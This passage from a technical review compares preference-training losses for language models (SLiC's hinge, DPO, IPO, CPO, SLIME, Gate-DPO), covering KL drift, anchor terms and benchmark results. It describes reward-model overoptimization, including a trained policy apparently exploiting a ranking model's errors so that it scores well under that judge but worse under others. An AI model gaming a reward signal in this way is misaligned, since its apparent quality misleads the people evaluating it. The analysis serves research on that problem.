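|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | About 1 | 1 nat | Lowest |
| Squared hinge | About 1 | 1 nat | Lowest |
| Hinge | About 10 | 0.1 nats | In the middle |
| Logistic | About 10 | None | Highest |

At small $\beta$, the losses produced about the same drift. The best values of $\beta$ are approximate. In a separate plot for the logistic loss, for example, the best $\beta$ was about 1.

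At large $\beta$, the hinge falls between the logistic and squared losses, which agrees with the argument from the tails of the losses. By the same argument, DPO should need a larger $\beta$ than the hinge, but both did best at around 10. To reach the same peak, the hinge needed a target about ten times closer than the squared loss did.

The squared hinge helps explain why the squared loss drifts less. Like the plain hinge, it has no gradient past its target, yet its KL was as low as that of the squared loss, so pulling back pairs that overshoot can't be the main reason. Both squared losses push less as a pair approaches the target. They also settle at smaller margins when similar pairs have conflicting labels, whereas the plain hinge pushes the margin toward $1/\beta$ whenever a majority of the labels agree.

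The best $\beta$ also depends on the labels and the judge. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had a prompted PaLM 2 model compare 2,000 summaries with the reference model's. Nearly all the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, which puts the hinge's target at 1 to 10 nats. Their best results were again similar, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

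The policies in these experiments were small. The paper's appendix lists 110 million parameters for the models in the KL comparison and 700 million for those in related experiments, but labels both sizes "Large".

### Large drift with small margins

Tang and colleagues also tracked KL divergence alongside the offline penalty, the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ on the training pairs. Where the two were well correlated, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and KL from about 0.3 to 32 nats. The researchers describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true in absolute terms, but both quantities grew by a factor of about 100.

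A penalty of 3 corresponds to a typical $\rho$ of about 2.5 nats. A model can therefore be about 30 nats from the reference while the margins of its training pairs have shifted by only 2 or 3 nats. A hinge with $\beta = 0.1$ has a target of 10 nats, so its gradient would still be at full strength on most pairs.

### One epoch with Pythia models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and the log-ratio hinge on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on Reddit TL;DR, the researchers trained it for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

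All three losses led to overoptimization. Win rates rose with KL and then fell, both across values of $\beta$ and within single runs. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept growing. With 128 pairs per batch, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was reduced for warm-up during the first 150.

The hinge loss performed much like DPO's logistic loss. IPO's squared loss generally reached lower KL at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to overoptimization, with little or none in the largest model. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted further than the larger models at the same settings, had lower win rates, and started to overoptimize almost immediately.

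With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment can't detect a small difference between the hinge and DPO. Both losses also overoptimized in a test with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on dialogue data, so the general pattern isn't limited to Pythia. That test did not include IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but not a particular equation.

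The usual training metrics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and the hinge, win rate had almost no correlation with either the loss or the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models had both better metrics and higher win rates.

### Was the hinge's target out of reach?

The hinge loss has no gradient once a pair's log-ratio margin reaches $1/\beta$, while DPO's loss always has one, so one would expect the hinge to drift less. One explanation for their similar drift in *Scaling Laws* is that $\beta$ was too small for the pairs to reach that margin. This can't be tested directly because the paper's text doesn't list the seven values of $\beta$ or count the pairs that reached the margin. An indirect test may be possible, since the explanation also implies a result for IPO.

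Suppose a single pair is trained by plain gradient descent, with no influence from other pairs, and the first step moves it equally far under each loss. Let $s$ be the length of training divided by the time the hinge loss needs to reach its target. A smaller $\beta$ moves the target further away, so it lowers $s$ for a run of fixed length. At the end of training, the scaled margin $\beta\rho$ is $\min(s, 1)$ for the hinge loss, $1 - e^{-s}$ for the squared loss, and the solution of $\beta\rho + e^{\beta\rho} = 1 + 2s$ for the logistic loss.

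| $s$ | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.00 |

IPO drifted less than the other two. If the target had been far out of reach, as in the first row, it would have drifted as much as they did. The results look more like the middle rows, where the hinge and logistic losses are close together and the squared loss is behind. In those rows, the target is near enough that the squared loss's gradient has shrunk, but training with the logistic loss has not yet gone far past the target.

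The same calculation fits much of what Tang and colleagues found. At small $\beta$, all their losses produced about the same drift, as in the first row, and at large $\beta$ the logistic loss produced more drift than the hinge, as in the last row. But the squared loss had lower KL than the hinge in their experiment, while the last row gives the two the same margin. The calculation uses a single pair, so it leaves out the effects of other pairs and conflicting labels, and KL also depends on responses outside the data.

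A distant target therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. The paper attributes IPO's advantage to its fixed margin, but the hinge also has a fixed margin, so that can't be the whole reason either. The shape of the loss below the target seems to matter at least as much as having a target.

Comparisons at equal $\beta$ also depend on how a paper defines IPO. *Scaling Laws* gives IPO's squared loss the same target as the hinge, $1/\beta$. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, uses $1/\beta$ for the hinge but $1/(2\beta)$ for IPO. Under that convention, IPO's target is half the hinge's at every $\beta$, which alone could reduce its drift.

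### Final margins under the logistic and squared losses

Agarwal and colleagues did not test a hinge loss, but they trained for longer and reported the final margins. In their T5 experiments on TL;DR, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare each trained model's summaries with the starting model's on quality and conciseness.

With the logistic loss, the win rate peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, the win rate took a similar time to peak but stayed near that level. The log-likelihoods of both responses fell under every loss, mildly with the squared loss but very steeply with the logistic loss. The researchers suspect that this steep fall caused the collapse.

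| Loss | $\beta$ | Reference model | Average final margin (nats) | $\beta$ × margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1 | Yes | 73.2 | 7.3 |
| Logistic | 0.1 | No | 72.9 | 7.3 |
| Squared | 0.5 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Squared | 0.5 | No | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The margins are log-ratio margins in the rows with a reference model and plain margins in the others. Leaving out the reference model barely changed their size.

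The gap between 73 and 5 nats overstates the effect of the loss, because the two losses used different values of $\beta$. Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for both. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss did about equally well at all three, and they reported it at 0.5, where its target is 2 nats; at 0.1 the target would have been 10 nats. In units of $1/\beta$, the logistic margins are about three times as large as the squared-loss margins, compared with about fifteen times in nats.

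The squared loss's final margins are also more than twice its target, although the average margin under a squared loss shouldn't exceed the target once training has settled. The figures may be averages of absolute values, or the last batch may have been unusual, so they are only a rough guide.

DPO reached a final margin of 73 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. A hinge loss with the same $\beta$ would have zero gradient on a pair once its margin passed 10 nats. Many pairs would probably reach that margin in a run of this length, and the hinge's results could then differ clearly from DPO's. The hinge might also avoid the collapse, but nobody has shown this, and the likelihood lost per nat of margin could differ between the two losses.

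### Length growth under the original loss

The SLiC-HF paper reports the clearest sign of drift under the original SLiC loss. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length, despite the anchor term. Training on ranked samples from the fine-tuned model converged reliably.

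The KL divergence between two models is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of their output lengths. Length therefore gives only a lower bound on KL, but a model whose summaries keep getting longer has drifted, whatever its loss on the pairs.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that direct training suffers because the comparisons contain text unlike what the model would write. The plain margin may add to the problem, because it requires the largest shifts on pairs where $y^+$ is much longer than $y^-$. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries raised the average length from 24 to 31 words, which suggests that people preferred longer summaries than the model usually wrote. Two samples from the same model are more likely to start with similar likelihoods and reach zero loss early.

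Results from Liu and colleagues give limited support to this second explanation. For summaries, putting the reference model inside the hinge, which removes most of the length effect, helped much more on the human comparisons than on samples from the fine-tuned model. However, these runs had no anchor term, and on dialogue the gain was large with both kinds of data.

The model converged but still drifted from its starting point. Training on ranked samples lengthened the average summary from 24 words to about 38, or 41 with 64 samples per post instead of eight.

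Controlling length doesn't remove overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws* tested DPO with a length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The penalty changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but quality still fell at high KL. The paper also measured how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in models trained with DPO. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model, and in runs with a tight constraint on KL. The paper hypothesizes that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint relies more on simple features such as length.

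### Sampling from the policy that training aims for

Liu and colleagues went a step further than training on the fine-tuned model's samples. In theory, the pairs should come from the optimal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Their method, rejection sampling optimization (RSO), approximates samples from it:

1. A ranking model with 11 billion parameters learns from the human comparisons. Comparing each response with a fixed baseline response gives its reward $r$.
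2. The fine-tuned model generates 64 responses to each prompt.
3. The algorithm accepts each response with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among those not yet accepted. It repeats this until it has eight.
4. The ranking model labels pairs of the accepted responses, and the language model trains on them.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, a response whose reward is 1 below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance on each pass. A very large $\beta$ would accept every response, while a very small one would keep only the highest-scoring responses, so selection would rely entirely on the ranking model. This $\beta$ is separate from the scale inside the training loss.

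The table shows how often a prompted PaLM 2 model preferred the trained model's response over the target text in the dataset. All runs used a 770-million-parameter T5 model and no anchor term.

| Task | Source of pairs | Logistic | Log-ratio hinge | Plain hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Human comparisons | 67.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| Summaries | Fine-tuned model | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
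| Summaries | RSO | 71.9% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue | Human comparisons | 24.0% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Dialogue | Fine-tuned model | 39.6% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Dialogue | RSO | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.6% |

On dialogue, changing the source of the pairs mattered much more than changing the loss. Switching from the human comparisons to the model's own samples added 13 to 16 points, while the logistic and log-ratio hinge losses were never more than 4 points apart.

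Crowd workers also preferred RSO. For summaries, they chose its output 46% to 48% of the time, depending on the loss, against 21% for training on the human comparisons and 10% or 11% for training on the fine-tuned model's samples. The PaLM 2 results had the last two methods in the opposite order for summaries, but the same order as the workers' results for dialogue. Neither the logistic loss nor the log-ratio hinge was clearly better with RSO.

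Liu and colleagues did not report KL, but their reward models give a rough indication of overoptimization. For summaries with RSO, the ranking model gave the plain hinge the highest win rate, followed by the log-ratio hinge and then the logistic loss. PaLM 2 gave the reverse order. The separate "gold" reward model gave the same order as the ranking model, but it was trained on the same human comparisons and probably shared some of its errors.

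The plain hinge showed the same pattern on news articles, which the researchers used to test transfer. With RSO, it had the highest win rate under the ranking model (71.6%) and the lowest under PaLM 2 (35.5%), compared with 69.8% and 42.2% for the log-ratio hinge. This suggests that the hinge exploits the ranking model more when it has no anchor term or reference model. On dialogue, however, the logistic loss had the highest win rate under all three judges. The researchers also chose each checkpoint by its win rate under the ranking model, which favors checkpoints that exploit that model's errors.

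### Fresh samples during training

RSO draws its samples once, before training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead drew new samples throughout training. The current model writes two responses to a prompt, and another language model marks the better one. Training then updates the model on this pair using the chosen loss. The paper applies this procedure to DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarization and dialogue. In human evaluations, the online versions beat both the offline versions and RLHF.

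This paper's SLiC results probably concern the log-ratio hinge, even though three members of the SLiC-HF team worked on the paper. *BPO* defines SLiC that way, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) similarly lists SLiC-HF as a hinge loss with no anchor.

Online sampling could limit harmful drift in a way that a fixed dataset can't. If the model starts writing strange responses, they soon appear in the new pairs, and the hinge loss lowers their likelihood when the annotator marks them as worse. If the annotator prefers them, online training will make them more common. This feedback doesn't keep the model near the reference, so a higher win rate doesn't show that the online models drifted less.

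### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measured KL divergence for the full original loss, which combines a plain hinge with an anchor term. The two that measured KL under a hinge left out the anchor, and SLiC-HF reported only win rates, ROUGE scores and lengths.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the anchor when they varied its weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 500 with the plain hinge. The win rate stayed between 90.1% and 90.8% under the ranking model and was also flat under PaLM 2. Such a small change is surprising given the thousandfold increase from 0.5 to 500. At $\lambda = 500$, one would expect the cross-entropy term to dominate and keep the model close to the fine-tuned one, whose summaries win far less often. The fine-tuned model may already have fitted the anchor texts so well that the term had little gradient left, or the code may have scaled the term differently.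 Measuring KL at each weight would show whether the anchor restrained the model at all.

More recent work has similar gaps. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) included SLiC-HF in a chat benchmark that follows the *SimPO* setup, where the anchor is the preferred response. They separately studied the trade-off between KL and win rate on dialogue with Gemma 2 2B, but only for variants of DPO.

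Lee and colleagues' own variant adjusts $\beta$ for each pair during training. It estimates how the pair's plain margin would change if $\beta$ were slightly higher or lower, without training additional models. If a slightly lower or higher $\beta$ would separate the two responses better, the method uses that value for the pair. They report a better trade-off than with a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In a log-ratio hinge, the same adjustment would give each pair its own target margin, but they did not test this.

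The models in all these experiments are small and old by the standards of 2026. The largest one whose KL was measured under a hinge loss is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, from a family released in 2023. Zhao and colleagues applied the original loss to an 11-billion-parameter T5 model and raised its win rate under the ranking model from 62.3% to 96.1%, but the only measure of drift they reported was an average length of 37 words.

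The responses were also short. The margin is summed over tokens, so a 10-nat shift averages 0.25 nats per token in a 40-token summary but 0.01 in a 1,000-token answer. On long answers, a hinge with $\beta = 0.1$ could therefore reach its target with a much smaller change to each token's probability, and it may not match DPO as closely as it did on short summaries.

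## Later losses that combine a margin with an anchor

Some later methods keep SLiC's anchor term but replace the hinge with a logistic loss, while others keep a hinge but apply it to a different quantity. A few papers report tests that remove one part of the loss at a time. In the two clearest ablations, removing the anchor hurt the model more than removing the hinge or the whole preference term.

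### CPO: a logistic loss on the plain margin

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is the closest relative of the original SLiC loss. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it for machine translation, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

Replacing the first term with a hinge would give the version of SLiC that uses $y^+$ as the anchor text, with $\lambda = 1$.

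The first term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. The paper proves that this is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss whose reference model is the ideal policy behind the preferred responses. The SFT model doesn't appear in the proof, so the bound is no reason to expect the trained model to stay near it. The second term comes from a limit on the forward KL divergence from the same ideal policy, so it doesn't keep the trained model near the SFT model either.

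The experiments used ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For each sentence, two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated three translations, one each from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. The best became $y^+$ and the worst $y^-$. The table gives average scores from the same two scoring models over five languages.

| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
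|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Fine-tuning on $y^+$ | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

Fine-tuning on $y^+$ amounts to using CPO's anchor alone, so any further gain from CPO comes from the preference term. That term accounts for most of the gain when translating from English and less of it when translating into English. The same two scoring models chose the pairs and graded the results, which could favor CPO. But when the researchers chose pairs with only one of the models, scores from both improved by similar amounts.

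*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) tested each term separately. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter ALMA model that had already gone through CPO, tuned the settings for each loss, and measured how often the model hallucinated:

| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.127% |
| Preference term alone | 3.556% |
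| Anchor alone | 0.078% |
| Both | 0.005% |

Without the anchor, the model hallucinated 28 times as often as before training. With both terms, it hallucinated far less often than with the anchor alone. Liu and colleagues' plain hinge worked about equally well with and without an anchor, but they used a different task and model. Their hinge also has zero gradient once the margin is reached, whereas the gradient of CPO's logistic term shrinks but never reaches zero.

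### Hinge and logistic losses with the same kind of anchor

Benchmarks that follow the *SimPO* setup train both SLiC and CPO on the plain margin with an anchor on $y^+$, so the main difference is the shape of the preference loss. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, tuned both methods and DPO. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | SLiC | CPO | DPO |
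|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 11.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 23.1 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 27.9 | 28.1 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, second dataset | 32.6 | 32.7 | 46.6 |

SLiC and CPO are within 0.2 points of each other in three of the four rows. The last row is less reliable. SLiC's scores there match those of another method, RRHF, to within 0.1 points on all five measures in the paper, so both sets of scores may come from the same model. Without the length correction, CPO leads by 1 to 8 points, which suggests it produces longer answers.

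In a second benchmark, from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), CPO scores 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than SLiC after the length correction. So replacing the hinge with a logistic loss makes little difference to chat quality when the loss includes an anchor on $y^+$. This fits the earlier finding that such an anchor keeps training the model after the hinge reaches zero.

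### Adding the anchor to DPO

Yuan, Yu and colleagues also added a supervised term on preferred responses to DPO:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\rho) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

Of the $\lambda$ values tested when training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2. In the table, "agreement" is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model assigns a higher likelihood to $y^+$ than to $y^-$.

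| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with anchor, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The anchor helped little. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ on the same benchmark they used to report results.

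The weight is also smaller than it looks. The researchers stopped the sweep at 0.5 because the weighted supervised loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. DPO's loss always starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4 nats. A whole chat response would have a loss of hundreds of nats, so the code almost certainly averaged over tokens, although the formula shows a sum. For a 300-token response, a weight of 0.03 on the average equals 0.0001 on the sum. DPO's gradient on the log-probability of $y^+$ starts at $0.5\beta$, or 0.005 at the $\beta$ of 0.01 used here, so the anchor's gradient was only about 2% as large. Even at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the two losses were about equal, it would have been a third as large.

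Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are hard to compare because the anchor's strength depends on whether the code averages over tokens. In CPO's formula, the gradient with respect to the log-likelihood of $y^+$ has size 1 from the anchor and at most $\beta = 0.1$ from the preference term. If the code averages over tokens, the anchor's gradient for a 30-token translation falls to about 0.03. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models (2024) describes adding the same anchor to DPO with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep preferred responses from losing likelihood.

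Yuan, Yu and colleagues propose HyPO, which has no anchor and replaces $\rho$ in the DPO loss with $m - \max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$, where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's margin. The loss is the same as DPO's when the reference model ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise uses the plain margin, as SLiC does. For example, if the reference model has a margin of −3 nats and training has raised it to −1, the order is still wrong. At $\beta = 1$, the size of DPO's gradient with respect to the margin has already fallen to 0.12, while HyPO's is 0.73. Such pairs are common. Even a reference model already trained with SimPO misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. In this experiment, using the plain margin for those pairs helped more than the anchor did.

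### Holding the pair's total probability

An anchor on $y^+$ always pushes that response up, even if it has lost no likelihood. Im and colleagues instead penalize changes in the combined probability of the two responses:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero at the start of training and rises if the total increases or decreases.

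In the earlier example where both responses became 100 times less likely and the margin stayed the same, the penalty is $\lambda(\log 0.01)^2$, or about $21\lambda$, if each response is a single token. Moving probability from $y^-$ to $y^+$ without changing their total adds no penalty. The penalty is much weaker for long responses because it uses the average per token. If two 100-token responses each lose 10 nats, the penalty is $0.01\lambda$.

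The gradient is largest for the least likely tokens, which account for much of the likelihood lost under DPO. With the penalty, preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood during training on UltraFeedback. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their version of DPO also divides log-likelihoods by length, so these gains may not come from the penalty alone. The SimPO version is a cleaner test because SimPO already adjusts for length. Adding the penalty to SimPO left the likelihood of preferred responses about the same but made the likelihood of rejected responses fall much further.

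### A separate hinge for each response

APO-hinge-zero puts a hinge on each response instead of on the difference between them. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, adapted it from APO-zero, a loss designed to make $y^+$ more likely and $y^-$ less likely than under the reference model. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the two responses, the loss is

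$$\max(0,\ 1 - \beta r^+) + \max(0,\ 1 + \beta r^-)$$

The loss reaches zero when $y^+$ has gained $1/\beta$ nats and $y^-$ has lost $1/\beta$ nats. The paper is inconsistent about the scale. It first defines $r$ as $\beta$ times the log-ratio and then multiplies by $\beta$ again in the loss, which would put each target at $1/\beta^2$, or 100 nats at the training value of $\beta = 0.1$. A later section defines $r$ without $\beta$, which gives 10 nats.

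Separate targets should limit how far both responses can fall together, but the limit takes effect late. While both hinges are active, the loss is $2 - \beta(r^+ - r^-)$, or $2 - \beta\rho$, so it depends only on the difference. With 10-nat targets:

| Change in $y^+$ | Change in $y^-$ | First hinge | Second hinge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −5 | −5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
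| −10 | −10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −20 | −20 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss penalizes a joint fall in likelihoods only after $y^-$ has reached its own target. Yao and colleagues found that log-ratios rarely reached that target at $\beta = 0.1$, so for most pairs the loss constrained absolute likelihoods no better than an ordinary log-ratio hinge. At $\beta$ of 1 or more, pairs saturated so early that training stalled.

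They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, for three epochs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model on the 805 prompts of the first AlpacaEval:

| Loss | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.92% | 16.39% |
| DPO | 34.41% | 15.02% |
| Log-ratio hinge | 34.60% | 16.37% |
| APO-zero | 34.02% | 15.68% |
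| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02% | 17.07% |
| APO-hinge-zero, smoothed | 34.10% | 12.67% |

APO-hinge-zero's 2-point lead over APO-zero could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation is about 1.7 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that the hinge reduces the bias toward long answers because easy pairs in which the longer answer wins saturate first, so that training then depends on the harder pairs. That would require many pairs to saturate, but they found that few did. The smoothed version replaces each hinge with a curve that never becomes flat, but the researchers think they set its $\beta$ too high, so its low score is little evidence of whether a hard cutoff matters.

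Yao and colleagues didn't measure likelihoods, but *Gradient-Gated DPO* did for a related loss, Cal-DPO. This loss adds squared penalties that pull the two log-ratios toward $+1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$. If both responses fall by $x$ nats from the reference, these penalties rise by $2x^2$, so they resist a joint fall from the start. On Pythia-410M, DPO made preferred responses much less likely, but their log-likelihood rose by 1.03 nats under Cal-DPO.

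### SLIME: an anchor, a floor and a gated hinge

*SLIME* keeps both parts of the original SLiC loss and adds protection for the worse response. With the settings from its experiments, the loss for a pair is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{Anchor:}\quad -0.1 \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

$$\text{Floor:}\quad 0.1\ \mathbb{E}_{t \in y^-}\left[\text{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - 1.25\big)^{2.5}\right]$$

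$$\text{Gated hinge:}\quad \max(0,\ 1.5 - m)\ \sigma\big(-2.5\,(m - 1)\big)$$

The anchor raises the likelihood of $y^+$. The floor averages over the tokens of $y^-$ and keeps them from becoming extremely unlikely, because rejected responses often contain correct grammar and partly sound reasoning, which the model shouldn't unlearn. Here $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$. Before multiplying by the weight of 0.1, a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.04 to the average, one with probability 0.01 adds 21, and one with probability 0.0001 adds 179.

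The third term is the softened hinge described earlier, with a target of 1.5 nats and a gate centered at 1 nat. Its push on the margin is 1.19 at $m = 0$, 0.81 at $m = 1$ and 0.22 just below the target, then drops to zero at the target. A plain hinge would push with a strength of 1 until the target. Once the margin reaches the target, the anchor still raises the probability of $y^+$, and the floor still raises the probabilities of the tokens in $y^-$.

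The paper's main text and appendix imply different targets. The main text defines the margin with summed log-likelihoods, so the target is 1.5 nats for the whole response. The appendix averages log-likelihoods over tokens, so the target is 1.5 nats per token, or 150 nats for two 100-token responses. Most pairs could saturate under the summed definition, but almost none would under the per-token one.

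The researchers trained three base models on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations on a scale from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult prompts.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
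| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME has the highest MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard, its error ranges overlap with DPO's on every model, and DPO is ahead on Llama. The paper attributes SimPO's collapse on Gemma to preferred responses becoming less likely, but it didn't measure likelihoods and used the same SimPO setting for all three models.

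They then removed each part in turn on Gemma3-4B:

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the floor | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft gate | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Without the anchor, the MT-Bench score falls almost to DPO's 5.15. The ablation's smaller drops are hard to distinguish from noise. When the researchers changed only the exponent in the floor, to 1, 1.5, 2 or 3, scores ranged from 5.66 to 5.86 with no clear pattern. Every run used the same random seed. The ablation therefore supports the anchor, at least on MT-Bench, but not the hard margin, which is the part closest to SLiC's hinge.

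### Weakening the push against the worse response

Gate-DPO, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, protects preferred responses without an anchor. Because lowering an already improbable response further teaches the model little, it multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $G$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r^+ - G\,r^-)\big), \qquad G = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

In the sequence-level version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in $y^-$ and $\tau$ is 0.10. The gate $G$ is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $s = 0.05$. In the token-level version, $s$ is the tenth percentile of those probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005. This gate never falls below 0.44, because $s$ can't be negative. Training treats $G$ as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by changing $G$.

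The gate acts directly on the gradient entanglement described earlier. To first order, the change in $y^+$ is proportional to $\|g^+\|^2 - G\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$, and the change in $y^-$ to $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - G\|g^-\|^2$. For the example in which DPO makes both responses less likely, with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.7:

| Gate | Change in $y^+$ | Change in $y^-$ | Change in margin |
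|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | −0.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| 0.44 (token-level minimum) | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| 0.007 (sequence-level minimum) | +1.0 | +1.4 | −0.4 |

When the gate is partly closed, the margin keeps growing while $y^+$ becomes more likely, but the margin shrinks when the gate is nearly closed, because the gradient of $y^+$ then determines how the likelihoods of both responses change. The gate reopens as $y^-$ becomes more likely again.

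The gate also delays saturation. If the log-probability of $y^-$ has fallen by 10 nats and the gate is at 0.44, only 4.4 nats enter the loss, so the pair keeps a stronger gradient for longer. A gated log-ratio hinge with $\beta = 0.1$ would also still be active at a point where the ordinary hinge had reached zero, but the experiments did not include a hinge.

The experiments covered four models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters and two preference datasets. Gate-DPO made preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations, using the same thresholds throughout. Ordinary DPO's effect varied widely. On the dialogue data, it lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by a large amount with Pythia-410M, by 6.24 nats with Qwen1.5-7B, and by only 0.06 nats with LLaMA-7B. Adding the gate to IPO turned a small decrease on Pythia into an increase of about 1 nat.

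The evidence that gating improves the model's answers is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, at rates of 52.0% to 68.7%, but all the comparisons used the same 30 prompts.

### How the methods compare

The table's last column gives the reported effect on the likelihood of preferred responses, with a dash where the experiments above reported none.

| Method | When the preference term stops pushing | What the loss holds in place | Reference model | Effect on preferred responses |
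|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SLiC | At $m = \delta$ | A fixed target text | No | Rose in one run with $y^+$ as the anchor |
| CPO | Never | $y^+$ | No | — |
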